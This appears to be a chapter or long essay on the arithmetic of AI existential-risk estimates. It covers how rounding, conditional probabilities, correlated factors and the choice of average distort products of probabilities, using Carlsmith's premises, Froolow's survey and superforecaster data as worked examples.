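The shares are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, and in AI risk the ranges are as subjective as the central values. An estimator who felt more confident about D, and wrote down 0.005 to 0.05 without doing any experiments, would also find that B now has the largest share. People tend to have reasons for wanting a narrow range, since a programme whose estimated value spans three orders of magnitude is awkward to present to a funder. Saltelli and colleagues observe that when an honest analysis produces an inconveniently wide spread, modellers may be tempted to adjust the input ranges until the output looks more useful. Before relying on a ranking of the factors, it helps to ask where the widest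 and narrowest ranges came from, and whether the person who chose them would have been surprised by a value outside them.

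## What does rounding do to a product of probabilities?

People usually write 0.4 rather than 0.37, and rounding six factors this way can change their product about as much as moving one of them across its whole range. Rounding a single factor often matters little when its range is wide, as with D in the example programme, where the range is 0.001 to 0.1. But rounding error is much easier to avoid than most of the other errors in these estimates.

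Suppose an estimator rounds a probability p to the nearest multiple of a step d, such as 0.1 or 0.01. The recorded value can differ from p by at most half a step. Put the other way round, a recorded value r stands for anything from r − d/2 to r + d/2, which is how *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) represents rounded data. In a product, a factor's relative error passes straight through to the result, so the quantity to watch is

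largest relative error = (d/2)/p = d/(2p).

Rounding to a fixed step therefore causes the largest relative error in the smallest factors. Rounding to the nearest tenth can change a probability of 0.85 by 6 percent and one of 0.15 by 33 percent, and it turns anything below 0.05 into 0. If the factors are rounded to whole percentages, one near A's value of 0.5 could be off by 1 percent, and one near D's value of 0.02 by 25 percent.

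### Six factors of 0.35

Consider an estimate with six factors that are all really 0.35, in the hands of people who like to work in tenths.

| What the estimator records | Product | Relative to the true product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 six times | 0.0018 | 1 |
| 0.4 six times | 0.0041 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 six times | 0.0007 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 three times and 0.3 three times | 0.0017 | 0.94 |

Two people who agree exactly on every factor could round differently and publish results that differ 5.6-fold. That difference is nearly as wide as the sixfold 90 percent range for E in the example programme.

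The example of 0.35 is a deliberate worst case because it lies halfway between two rounding steps, whereas real factors can fall anywhere between steps. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.05 and +0.05, each has a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.029, which is 8.2 percent of 0.35. Independent errors partly cancel, so the relative error of the product grows only with the square root of the number of factors. For six factors near 0.35, it is about √6 × 8.2 percent, or 20 percent.

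Rounding errors do not cancel when an estimator always rounds in the same direction. Always rounding up to the next tenth adds 0.05 on average, so six factors near 0.35 give about 2.2 times the true product. With twelve factors, the result is five times the true product, while the typical random error is still only 29 percent. A worried estimator may round each factor up to be on the safe side, and a sceptical one may round down to avoid exaggerating. Either can change the result by a factor of two or more without making any argument about AI.

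Rounding has little effect on Carlsmith's estimate of 5.1 percent. All six of his probabilities are multiples of five percentage points. If he rounded them, the unrounded product could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.6 percent, but the typical error would be only about a third of a percentage point, because his factors are large compared with the rounding steps. Even the 3.9 to 6.6 percent range is much narrower than the 0.1 to 40 percent range he got from his own low and high guesses.

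### Near 0 and 1

If the right value for a factor is 0.4 percent and the form accepts only whole percentages, the nearest option is 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the other factors are. A person who doesn't want to call the event impossible will write 1 percent, which makes the product 2.5 times what it should be. The example programme has the same problem if its factors are rounded to one decimal place, because D becomes 0 and a programme that might be worth funding is estimated to have no value.

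Experienced forecasters do sometimes give a probability of exactly zero. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for subject experts and superforecasters. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum post about the results, reports that zeros made up between 3 and 6 percent of the answers to each of four extinction questions, and that most came from superforecasters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, another version of the post, leaves the zeros out of the averages and supposes that these people meant "astronomically low". That seems right, but we can't tell from a zero whether the forecaster meant one in a million or one in a trillion. Including even one zero would also have made any geometric mean zero, because a geometric mean is calculated from a product.

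Rounding to significant figures is safer than rounding to a fixed number of decimals because the rounding step shrinks with the factor. To one significant figure, 0.0043 becomes 0.004, an error of 7 percent, whereas to two decimals it becomes 0. The relative error with one significant figure is never more than a third, however small the factor, and is largest for numbers like 0.0015, halfway between 0.001 and 0.002. Using one significant figure makes no difference for the six factors of 0.35, because it gives the same result as one decimal. Two significant figures keep each error below 5 percent, so even six errors in the same direction cannot raise the product by more than about a third.

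At the top of the scale, rounding hardly affects a product. Replacing 99.6 percent with 99 lowers it by 0.6 percent. It matters a great deal, however, if the estimator multiplies the chances of getting safely past several dangers and subtracts the result from 1 to find the risk. With six dangers and a 99.6 percent chance of surviving each, the risk is 2.4 percent. Rounded down to 99, the same six numbers give 5.9 percent, and rounded up to 100 they give no risk at all. One remedy is to round the odds, as a technique described in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* does. A probability of 0.4 percent is odds of 1 to 249, and 99.6 percent is odds of 249 to 1, so rounding on a logarithmic scale of odds treats the two ends alike. (A reluctance to write numbers near 0 or 1 at all is also one proposed explanation for low products in many-step arguments.)

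### What rounding cost real forecasters

This assumes that the digits people round away contained information. If nobody can tell a 35 percent chance from a 40 percent one, rounding 0.35 to 0.4 loses no information.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested how rounding affects the accuracy of forecasts. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of one of a few equal bins and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the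 event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. The table shows how much worse the scores became, on average across questions, with medians in brackets.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| 3 bins | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| 2 bins | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |

Rounding the forecasts discarded useful information, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, which is roughly what rounding to tenths allows. Once the researchers had controlled for forecasting skill, numeracy and education predicted little of the difference in how much accuracy people lost. An hour of randomly assigned training helped people use finer probabilities.

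Forecasters had already rounded many of their forecasts before the researchers rounded any. Forty-nine percent of the forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another 25 percent were multiples of five.

Applying these percentages to AI risk would be a stretch, because the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed and nobody has a comparable record for events decades away. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* also objects to the method, arguing that on small data sets the score changes erratically as the rounding gets coarser, and that rounding can improve the scores of forecasters who do worse than chance. The erratic scores are less worrying with 380 questions.

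A bigger difficulty is that the Brier score measures absolute errors, while a product depends on relative ones. If the true chance is 35 percent, recording 40 percent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. If the true chance is 0.4 percent, recording 1 percent worsens it by only 0.000036, about 70 times less. Yet the second error multiplies a product by 2.5, and the first by only 1.14. In the lowest of the seven bins, which runs from 0 to 14 percent, rounding improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by half a percent, perhaps because some of them had been overconfident. But rounding a 1 percent factor to the middle of that bin, 7 percent, would make the product seven times too high. The tournament is good evidence that precision helps in the middle of the scale, but it probably understates how much precision matters for small factors.

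### When the answer format moves the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a test in which the form of the question affected the answers far more than any rounding would. It first asked 912 college graduates about extinction and had them answer in percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". titotal quotes the median answers in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

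| By 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

(titotal's own summary compares the 5 percent for all extinction with the 1 in 30 million for AI. The drop is about six orders of magnitude on either comparison.)

titotal, a blogger who doubts that such estimates are informative, explains the gap by anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain answer to drift toward whatever numbers the person has just seen. He points out that the anchor could work in both directions. The lightning example may have pulled answers down, but percentages may have pulled them up, because the percentages people meet in daily life are nearly all between 1 and 100. The test changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show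 which did the work, and it certainly does not show that the smaller answers are the right ones.

It also doesn't show what experts would do. In a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would leave a factor of several hundred. Later evidence gives some reason to trust the participants more than the public, but it doesn't show that the effect is smaller for them. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term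 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on those questions, and much better than educated members of the public. The Institute had also put better ways of eliciting low probabilities on its research list, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

An estimator can at least write each small factor both as a percentage and as a fraction. Someone who accepts 0.4 percent but hesitates at 1 in 250, which is the same probability, has not yet settled on a number.

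Some surveys round respondents' answers by having them choose from bins. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard this way, and the median answer before the event was 40 to 60 percent. Using the midpoint of 50 as a factor could be as much as 25 percent too high or 17 percent too low. The paper lists the bins among several possible reasons why this median was so far above the 5 percent median of AI researchers surveyed in 2023. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, which seems likely to matter more.

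People increasingly ask language models for probabilities, and the models round heavily too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in their answers to test questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its responses. Every model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20. That is a reason to doubt the digits in "87 percent", but the 0-to-20 scale doesn't help with small factors, because its lowest step above 0 is 5 percent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers only 25, 50, 75 or 95, and so rounds 43 to 50. The same model would round 2 to 25.

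The probabilities a model assigns to possible digits may carry finer information than the number it writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) compared the written number with an average over all the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The written numbers took at most 12 distinct values, while the averages took at least 630.

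Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the question from the 2023 survey and told them to use as many decimal places as they needed. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question. Each model's figure is an average of five answers, which hides how often it wrote exactly 10, so these figures don't show whether a preference for round numbers explains the clustering. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have published, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If so, an estimator who uses a model's 10 percent to check a human estimate is partly counting the same opinions twice.

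### Reporting the final figure

In a textbook for intelligence analysts, Mark Lowenthal warns that numerical probabilities can convey "a degree of precision that does not exist" (quoted by Friedman and colleagues). This is a fair worry about a final figure, but rounding the factors is a bad way to address it. An estimator who thinks a probability is between 0.2 and 0.5, with no reason to favour either end, should record 0.35 together with the range. The second digit comes only from taking the midpoint, and the range shows readers how imprecise the estimate is.

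Rounding intermediate results can also distort the product. If you multiply the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises in order and round the running product to a whole percentage at every step, you get 65, 52, 21, 14, 6 and 6 percent. Without the intermediate rounding, the final result is 5.1 percent. Each rounding was correct, but the last four were all upward, so the errors accumulated.

Rounding errors can no longer compound once the multiplication is finished, and the result should have no more digits than its range can support. For the example programme, the simulation gave a mean of 0.000032 and a 90 percent range from 0.0000001 to 0.00011, which can fairly be reported as "about 0.00003, and quite possibly a hundred times less". Capping the factors at 1 lowered the mean to 0.000028, which also rounds to 0.00003, so this technical choice, which shouldn't matter to readers, doesn't affect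 the result at one significant figure. By this standard, the personal estimate of 17.42 percent for AI catastrophe has at least two digits too many for a headline, but keeping them in the working lets others check the multiplication.

Comparisons between programmes should use the unrounded figures. Two estimates that both round to "about 0.00003" may be 0.000026 and 0.000034, the second 30 percent higher than the first. That difference may matter even though the range of uncertainty spans a factor of 1,000. If both estimates use the same values for A, B and F, those factors cancel when one result is divided by the other, and so does much of the uncertainty. The 30 percent difference then depends only on C, D and E.

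## What goes wrong when the factors are treated as independent?

The factors in an AI risk estimate usually depend on one another, and ignoring this can make their product thousands of times too small or several times too large. One mistake, the conditioning error, is to multiply stand-alone probabilities where the chain rule needs conditional ones. The other, the averaging error, is to average each factor over several experts or models of the world and then multiply the averages. The averaging error is harder to notice because a panel can make it even when every expert has conditioned correctly.

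### Multiplying stand-alone probabilities

In the example programme, B is the probability of catastrophe given that developers build dangerous AI, and its value is 0.2. The overall probability of such a catastrophe is only 0.1, because there is an even chance that nobody builds the AI. An estimator who uses 0.1 for B has already accounted for A, so multiplying by A again wrongly halves the result.

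The error grows with the number of factors. Suppose each of Carlsmith's six premises could be true only if all the earlier ones were. Their stand-alone probabilities would then be 65, 52, 20.8, 13.5, 5.4 and 5.1 percent, the running products of his conditional estimates. The last figure is already the probability that all six are true, but someone who multiplied all six figures would get 0.0026 percent, about 2,000 times too low.

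Some experienced forecasters seem to have judged Carlsmith's later premises on their own, without supposing that the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith's write-up lists the answers that 21 superforecasters gave individually before discussing the premises as a group. One put Disempowerment at 5 percent, Catastrophe at 6 percent and the overall risk at 5 percent. If the first two figures are conditional, they cap the overall risk at 0.3 percent, and all six of this person's answers multiply to 0.007 percent. Another gave 15 percent for Disempowerment, 10 percent for Catastrophe and 15 percent overall, but their six answers multiply to 0.4 percent.

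The conditioning error can also make a product too large. If the programme's research had a 30 percent chance of applying to advanced AI in general, but only a 10 percent chance in the futures that end in catastrophe, using the general figure for C would triple the programme's estimated benefit.

### Aida and Bjorn

A reader commenting on Froolow's article about uncertainty in Carlsmith's premises made up an extreme example of the averaging error. Aida gives each of six steps a 10 percent chance, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Both correctly assume at each step that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the six estimates gives a total of one in a million for Aida and 94 percent for Bjorn.

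Someone who trusts the two experts equally can average their totals, which gives 47 percent. Alternatively, they can average the experts' answers to each step, which gives 54.5 percent every time, and multiply the six averages, which gives 2.6 percent. Both procedures appear to give the experts equal weight.

Only the 47 percent is consistent with the chain rule. If Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right, the first step has a 54.5 percent chance of happening. But if it does happen, that is evidence for Bjorn, who expected it, and against Aida, who thought it unlikely. By Bayes' rule, the weight on Bjorn rises from 50 to 91 percent. The second step then has a probability of

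(0.5 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.91,

not 0.545. The table carries the calculation through all six steps.

| Step | Weight on Bjorn if the earlier steps happened | Probability of this step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 47.6% |
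| 6 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 47.1% |

By the third step it is almost certain whose view of the world is right, so nearly all the doubt is about the first step. The 2.6 percent figure would be correct only if a separate coin toss decided which of the two people was right at each step. It is hard to see why the world would work like that. Two people who disagree this much on all six questions probably disagree about something more basic, such as how difficult it is to control a system cleverer than its makers.

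A single estimator can make the same mistake. Someone torn between a pessimistic and an optimistic view of AI may answer every question with a probability somewhere between those the two views imply. Multiplying six such probabilities can give a far lower chance of catastrophe than estimating the risk under each view separately and then averaging the results.

### Covariance

For two uncertain factors X and Y, the gap between the two procedures has an exact formula:

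E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance of two factors, Cov(X, Y), is the mean of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]), where E[X] and E[Y] are the means of X and Y. It is positive if the two factors tend to be high together and low together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent.

We can check this with the first two steps of the Aida and Bjorn case, which each have a mean of 0.545. Both are 0.445 above the mean if Bjorn is right and 0.445 below it if Aida is right, so the covariance is 0.445², or 0.198. Adding this to the product of the means, 0.545² or 0.297, gives the 0.495 in the table's second row.

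With more than two factors the general formula gets long, but lognormal factors have a short one. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of factor i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the logarithms of factors i and j, dependence multiplies the mean of the product by

exp(sum of ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ over all pairs).

The six factors of the example programme make 15 pairs. With the 90 percent ranges used earlier, the products σᵢσⱼ add up to 9.2. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.92), or about 2.5, and the programme's mean benefit rises from 0.000032 to 0.00008. The median does not change. The 90 percent range widens from a factor of about 1,100 to a factor of about 4,200, because the factors now offset each other less often.

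The lognormal approximation exaggerates this a little, since it allows factors above 1. If every factor is capped at 1, the mean rises about 2.2 times, which is still a large increase for a correlation so weak that it would be hard to see in a scatter plot. Correlations of −0.1 would instead multiply the mean by 0.4, lowering it to about 0.000013. An estimator who doesn't know whether the correlations are positive or negative is therefore uncertain about the mean by a factor of about six, and none of the individual factors' ranges shows this uncertainty.

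### Easy and hard worlds

Negative dependence is easy to overlook when estimating what safety work achieves. The work may help least in the worlds with the most risk. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the risk of catastrophe is 0.02 and research can remove half of it. If it is hard, the risk is 0.38 and research can remove 1 percent of it.

| | Risk | Fraction removable | Reduction in risk |
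|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0100 |
| Hard world | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0038 |
| Average of the two worlds | 0.20 | 0.255 | 0.0069 |

Multiplying the average risk by the average removable fraction gives 0.051, more than seven times the true value of 0.0069. The covariance between the two, −0.0441, accounts for the whole difference.

Conditioning on catastrophe also gives the right answer. The hard world accounts for 95 percent of the catastrophes (0.38 out of 0.40), so the expected removable fraction, given that a catastrophe would otherwise happen, is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.0345. Multiplying that by the average risk of 0.20 gives 0.0069. The figure of 0.255 is the wrong one to multiply by because it weights the two worlds equally instead of by their shares of the catastrophes.

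Multiplying averages makes a risk look too small when the steps toward catastrophe share a cause, and it makes the benefit of safety work look too large when the same cause both raises the risk and makes that work less effective. A funder could make both mistakes in the same estimate, and they might or might not partly cancel.

### Froolow's survey

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) is the best-known attempt to include a whole community's uncertainty in Carlsmith's argument. It was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-making body financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund estimated about a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area), and said that an argument lowering this estimate below 3 percent would greatly change its plans. Froolow, a health economist,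 arrived at 1.6 percent.

Froolow's method comes from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's paper on the apparent absence of aliens. They collected published estimates of each quantity in the Drake equation, picked one at random for each quantity, multiplied the picks, and repeated this many times. The resulting spread represents what the research community does and doesn't know. Froolow did the same with answers from 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert.

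The questions followed Carlsmith's premises with two changes. All of them were conditional on AGI having been invented, so there was no Possibility step. A new step covered the chance that nobody would deliberately use the AGI to cause a catastrophe, because the competition was about AI that escapes control. Froolow changed answers of 0 and 100 percent to 1 and 99 percent because the calculation did not work with certainties.

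| Step, given the steps above | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
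| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages in this table are geometric means of odds. Each is calculated by converting the probabilities to odds (20 percent is 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root of the product for n answers, and converting the result back to a probability.

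For the main result, Froolow shuffled the answers among respondents. A computer took one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3 percent, and around 5 percent were 50 percent or more. The products had a geometric mean of odds of 1.6 percent and an arithmetic mean of about 9.6 percent.

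Froolow's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give about 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent leaves that unchanged. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that we live in one where it is very high.

This is true of a product of independent factors, but it does not explain the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent, which Froolow attributed to taking uncertainty seriously. One commenter pointed out that the mean of the shuffled products must equal the product of the six arithmetic means, so finding it doesn't require a simulation. Froolow calculated this product and got 9.7 percent. The respondents' uncertainty is the same in all three figures, so the fall from 18.7 to 9.7 percent comes from averaging each step differently, and the fall from 9.7 to 1.6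 percent comes from averaging the final products differently.

The 1.6 percent also depends heavily on a few very low answers. At another commenter's suggestion, Froolow dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to every question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent.

### Keeping each person's answers together

Shuffling treats each respondent's answers as independent of one another. Commenters asked what would happen if each respondent's six answers stayed together, and Froolow calculated the results. The table shows those results beside the Aida and Bjorn case.

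| | Answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Aida and Bjorn, arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Aida and Bjorn, geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Froolow's survey, arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Froolow's survey, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Shuffling nearly halved the arithmetic mean of the survey. Kept together, the answers average 17.3 percent, slightly above the Future Fund's own 15 percent. (The comparison is not exact, because some respondents skipped questions.)

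Froolow had warned in the essay that the method was very brittle if the parameters were correlated, and he called this the strongest objection to his argument. He still defended treating them as independent. He found more significant correlations between the answers than chance would produce, but most of them involved the question about alignment. He thought a change of about half was tolerable when the uncertainty in the calculation runs to orders of magnitude.

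A lack of significant correlations in the table is no reason to assume that the factors are independent. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to be about 0.3 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so correlations of 0.1 between all the questions would almost all have gone undetected. In the example programme, correlations of that size multiply the mean by 2.5, because their small effects accumulate over 15 pairs.

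One advantage of shuffling is that it turns 42 sets of answers into about 5.5 billion possible combinations, so the shape of the distribution no longer depends on 42 products. Shuffling may also remove a bias. If optimists give low answers to every question only because they are optimists, the correlation reflects the people answering, and an analyst might want to remove it. But the correlation belongs in the estimate if their answers are low because the same feature of the world would make several steps easier or harder. An analyst can't separate these two explanations using the survey, but it is easy to name features that would affect several steps. Very fast progress, for instance, would leave less time both to make systems safe and to learn how to contain them. At least some of the correlation should therefore stay.

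The independence assumption is less troubling in the Drake equation. An astronomer's estimate of how quickly stars form has no obvious connection with a biologist's estimate of how often life begins, and the published estimates mostly come from different people. Froolow's respondents each answered all six questions about the same scenario, so their answers are more likely to be related.

Froolow also compared the draws below 3 percent with those above 35 percent to find the steps on which they differed most. He singled out whether AGI would go on to disempower humanity, a question on which his self-described experts were also much more worried than everyone else. He recommended that funders pay for research on it. This advice probably holds even if the objections to the 1.6 percent are right, because the answers to that question varied widely however one combines them.

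### Which average suits a bet?

The choice of average changes Froolow's estimate more than shuffling the answers does. The arithmetic mean is about six times the geometric mean of odds when the answers are shuffled, and about seven and a half times when they are kept together.

The case for the arithmetic mean is based on betting. One commenter, who worked for the foundation behind the Future Fund but wrote in a private capacity, described a game with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2 percent or 98 percent of the time, with equal probability. The player wins if both coins land heads, so the chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and the player doesn't know which. Over many such games, players win 25 percent of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of the two chances, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent.

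The player can now take a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At 25 percent, its expected value is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20, or $5. At 9 percent, it is about −$11, so a player who uses the geometric mean of odds turns down a bet that makes money on average.

The case for the geometric mean of odds comes from combining forecasts. Its supporters point to large collections of past forecasts in which it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also treats the two ends of the probability scale alike, so 99.99 percent counts as a much stronger opinion than 99 percent, while the two are nearly the same in an arithmetic mean. Supporters also argue that it stops one alarmed person from dominating a group. If nine forecasters out of ten put a risk near zero and the tenth is certain of it, the arithmetic mean is still 10 percent.

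One critic of single-number estimates takes distrust of the arithmetic mean further, imagining a cosmologist who is asked for the chance that our world is a simulation and that somebody will switch it off. He has no idea, so he spreads his belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his arithmetic mean is 1 in 230, which a journalist prints as his prediction. This unsettling result comes from his choice of distribution. Ninety percent of the mean comes from the top order of magnitude, to which he gave 1 percent only because he decided to stop at a hundred. If he had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mean would have been ten times smaller. He should ask whether he believes in that 1 percent and, if he does, accept the mean as well.

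The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ten forecasters who have seen roughly the same evidence give ten noisy estimates of the same probability, and the geometric mean of odds may well be the best way to combine them. If the numbers instead describe different ways the world might be, one of which is true, the laws of probability require the arithmetic mean. A leading supporter of the geometric mean of odds made nearly the same distinction, recommending the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He thought the choice of average in Froolow's essay was a smaller fault than the assumption of independence, and that the right procedure was to combine the respondents' individual totals using the geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3 percent.

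*'Dissolving' AI Risk* mixes the two readings. Froolow describes the 5,000 products as worlds we might live in, more than half of which have a risk below 3 percent. On that reading, the chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 9.6 percent. If the products are a pool of opinions, 1.6 percent is a possible summary, but it no longer follows that we probably live in a low-risk world. Froolow replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds and that no single average could replace the distribution. That is reasonable advice for someone planning research, but a funder deciding whether to pay for a project needs one number, which should be the arithmetic mean over the possibilities the funder takes seriously.

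### The superforecasters' answers

The superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises can be used to test how much aggregation can distort a real set of estimates. Good Judgment collected the first answers in September 2022 from 21 forecasters working alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them, and everyone could revise their answers until a final round in May 2023.

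| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | After discussion, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Their own overall figure | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

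The superforecasters give lower probabilities than Carlsmith for each of the last three premises, and they differ from him most on Disempowerment. His figure for it is eight times their final one, compared with 2.6 times for Power-seeking and 2.4 times for Catastrophe. If they adopted his 40 percent for Disempowerment and changed nothing else, their product would rise from 0.2 to 1.7 percent.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly in response to these answers. He granted that he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had been gloomier, so to be consistent he had to become less confident when they were not. He did not lower it further because the written arguments had not moved him, he was unsure how far a good record on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does.

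The final medians multiply to much less than the group's overall figure of 1 percent. Even if Possibility were 100 percent, the product of the other five medians (90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 percent) would be only 0.26 percent. Between the two rounds, the product of the medians also fell by a factor of four while the overall figure tripled.

Aggregation could produce a gap like this even if every forecaster is consistent. For example, three forecasters might each estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 100 and 10 percent, the second 10 and 100 percent, and the third 10 and 10 percent. Each multiplies correctly, giving totals of 10, 10 and 1 percent. The median total is therefore 10 percent, but the median for each step is also 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives only 1 percent.

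Most of the superforecasters were consistent when they worked alone. Eighteen gave a number for all six premises and for the overall risk, and 15 of those gave an overall figure within a factor of two of the product of their six numbers. But the group's median answers for the premises multiplied to 0.9 percent, three times the group's median overall estimate of 0.3 percent. In the final round, the product was a fifth of the median overall estimate.

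Aggregation alone could therefore plausibly produce the fivefold gap in 2023, so the gap does not show that the superforecasters contradicted themselves. It does not rule that out either. Carlsmith's write-up gives only medians for the final round, the people who joined later may have judged the overall risk differently, and some forecasters may have set their overall figure by feel. Settling the question would require each forecaster's final six answers alongside their final total.

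The 2022 answers also show the averaging error. For the 20 forecasters who answered every premise, multiplying each forecaster's answers and then averaging the products gives 1.5 percent, but averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 0.9 percent. Two forecasters, with products of 16 and 7.8 percent, account for 80 percent of the 1.5 percent mean. The median product is about 0.14 percent, a tenth of the mean. A reader could quote any of these figures as the superforecasters' view, although the highest is about ten times the lowest, a larger ratio than the fivefold difference between the group's 1 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent.

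### Keeping the dependence in the estimate

The easiest way to avoid the conditioning error is to ask each question as if the earlier steps had already happened. The question about disempowerment could be "It is 2060. Companies have deployed power-seeking systems, and those systems have done more than a trillion dollars of damage. What is the chance that people now lose control for good?" instead of "What is the probability of disempowerment, conditional on premises one to four?" Asking the forecaster to describe how things got that far will show whether they have accepted the earlier steps. The finished answers can also be checked quickly, because the overall figure can't be larger than any single conditional answer or the product of any two. The two superforecasters with overall figures of 5 and 15 percent would have failed this check and could have been asked what they meant.

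The equivalent rule for the averaging error is to multiply each expert's answers together, or the answers under each model of the world, before averaging the results. Readers can't do this if a survey publishes only the average for each step, so each expert's full set of answers is worth publishing too.

A single estimator applies the same rule by splitting the estimate according to a hidden common cause, an unknown that would change the answers to several steps at once. For the example programme, this might be how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose the estimator got B, C and D by averaging over two equally likely worlds, one where making AI safe is easy and one where it is hard.

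| | B: it causes a catastrophe | C: the research applies | D: fraction of risk removed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.036 | 0.00026 |
| Hard world | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.000029 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.00014 |

The averages are the programme's usual values, and their product is 0.0004. The true average of the products is 0.00014, about a third as much. With A, E and F included, the programme's estimated benefit falls from 0.00003 to 0.000011. It falls only because the estimate now accounts for the research working best where there is least to fix.

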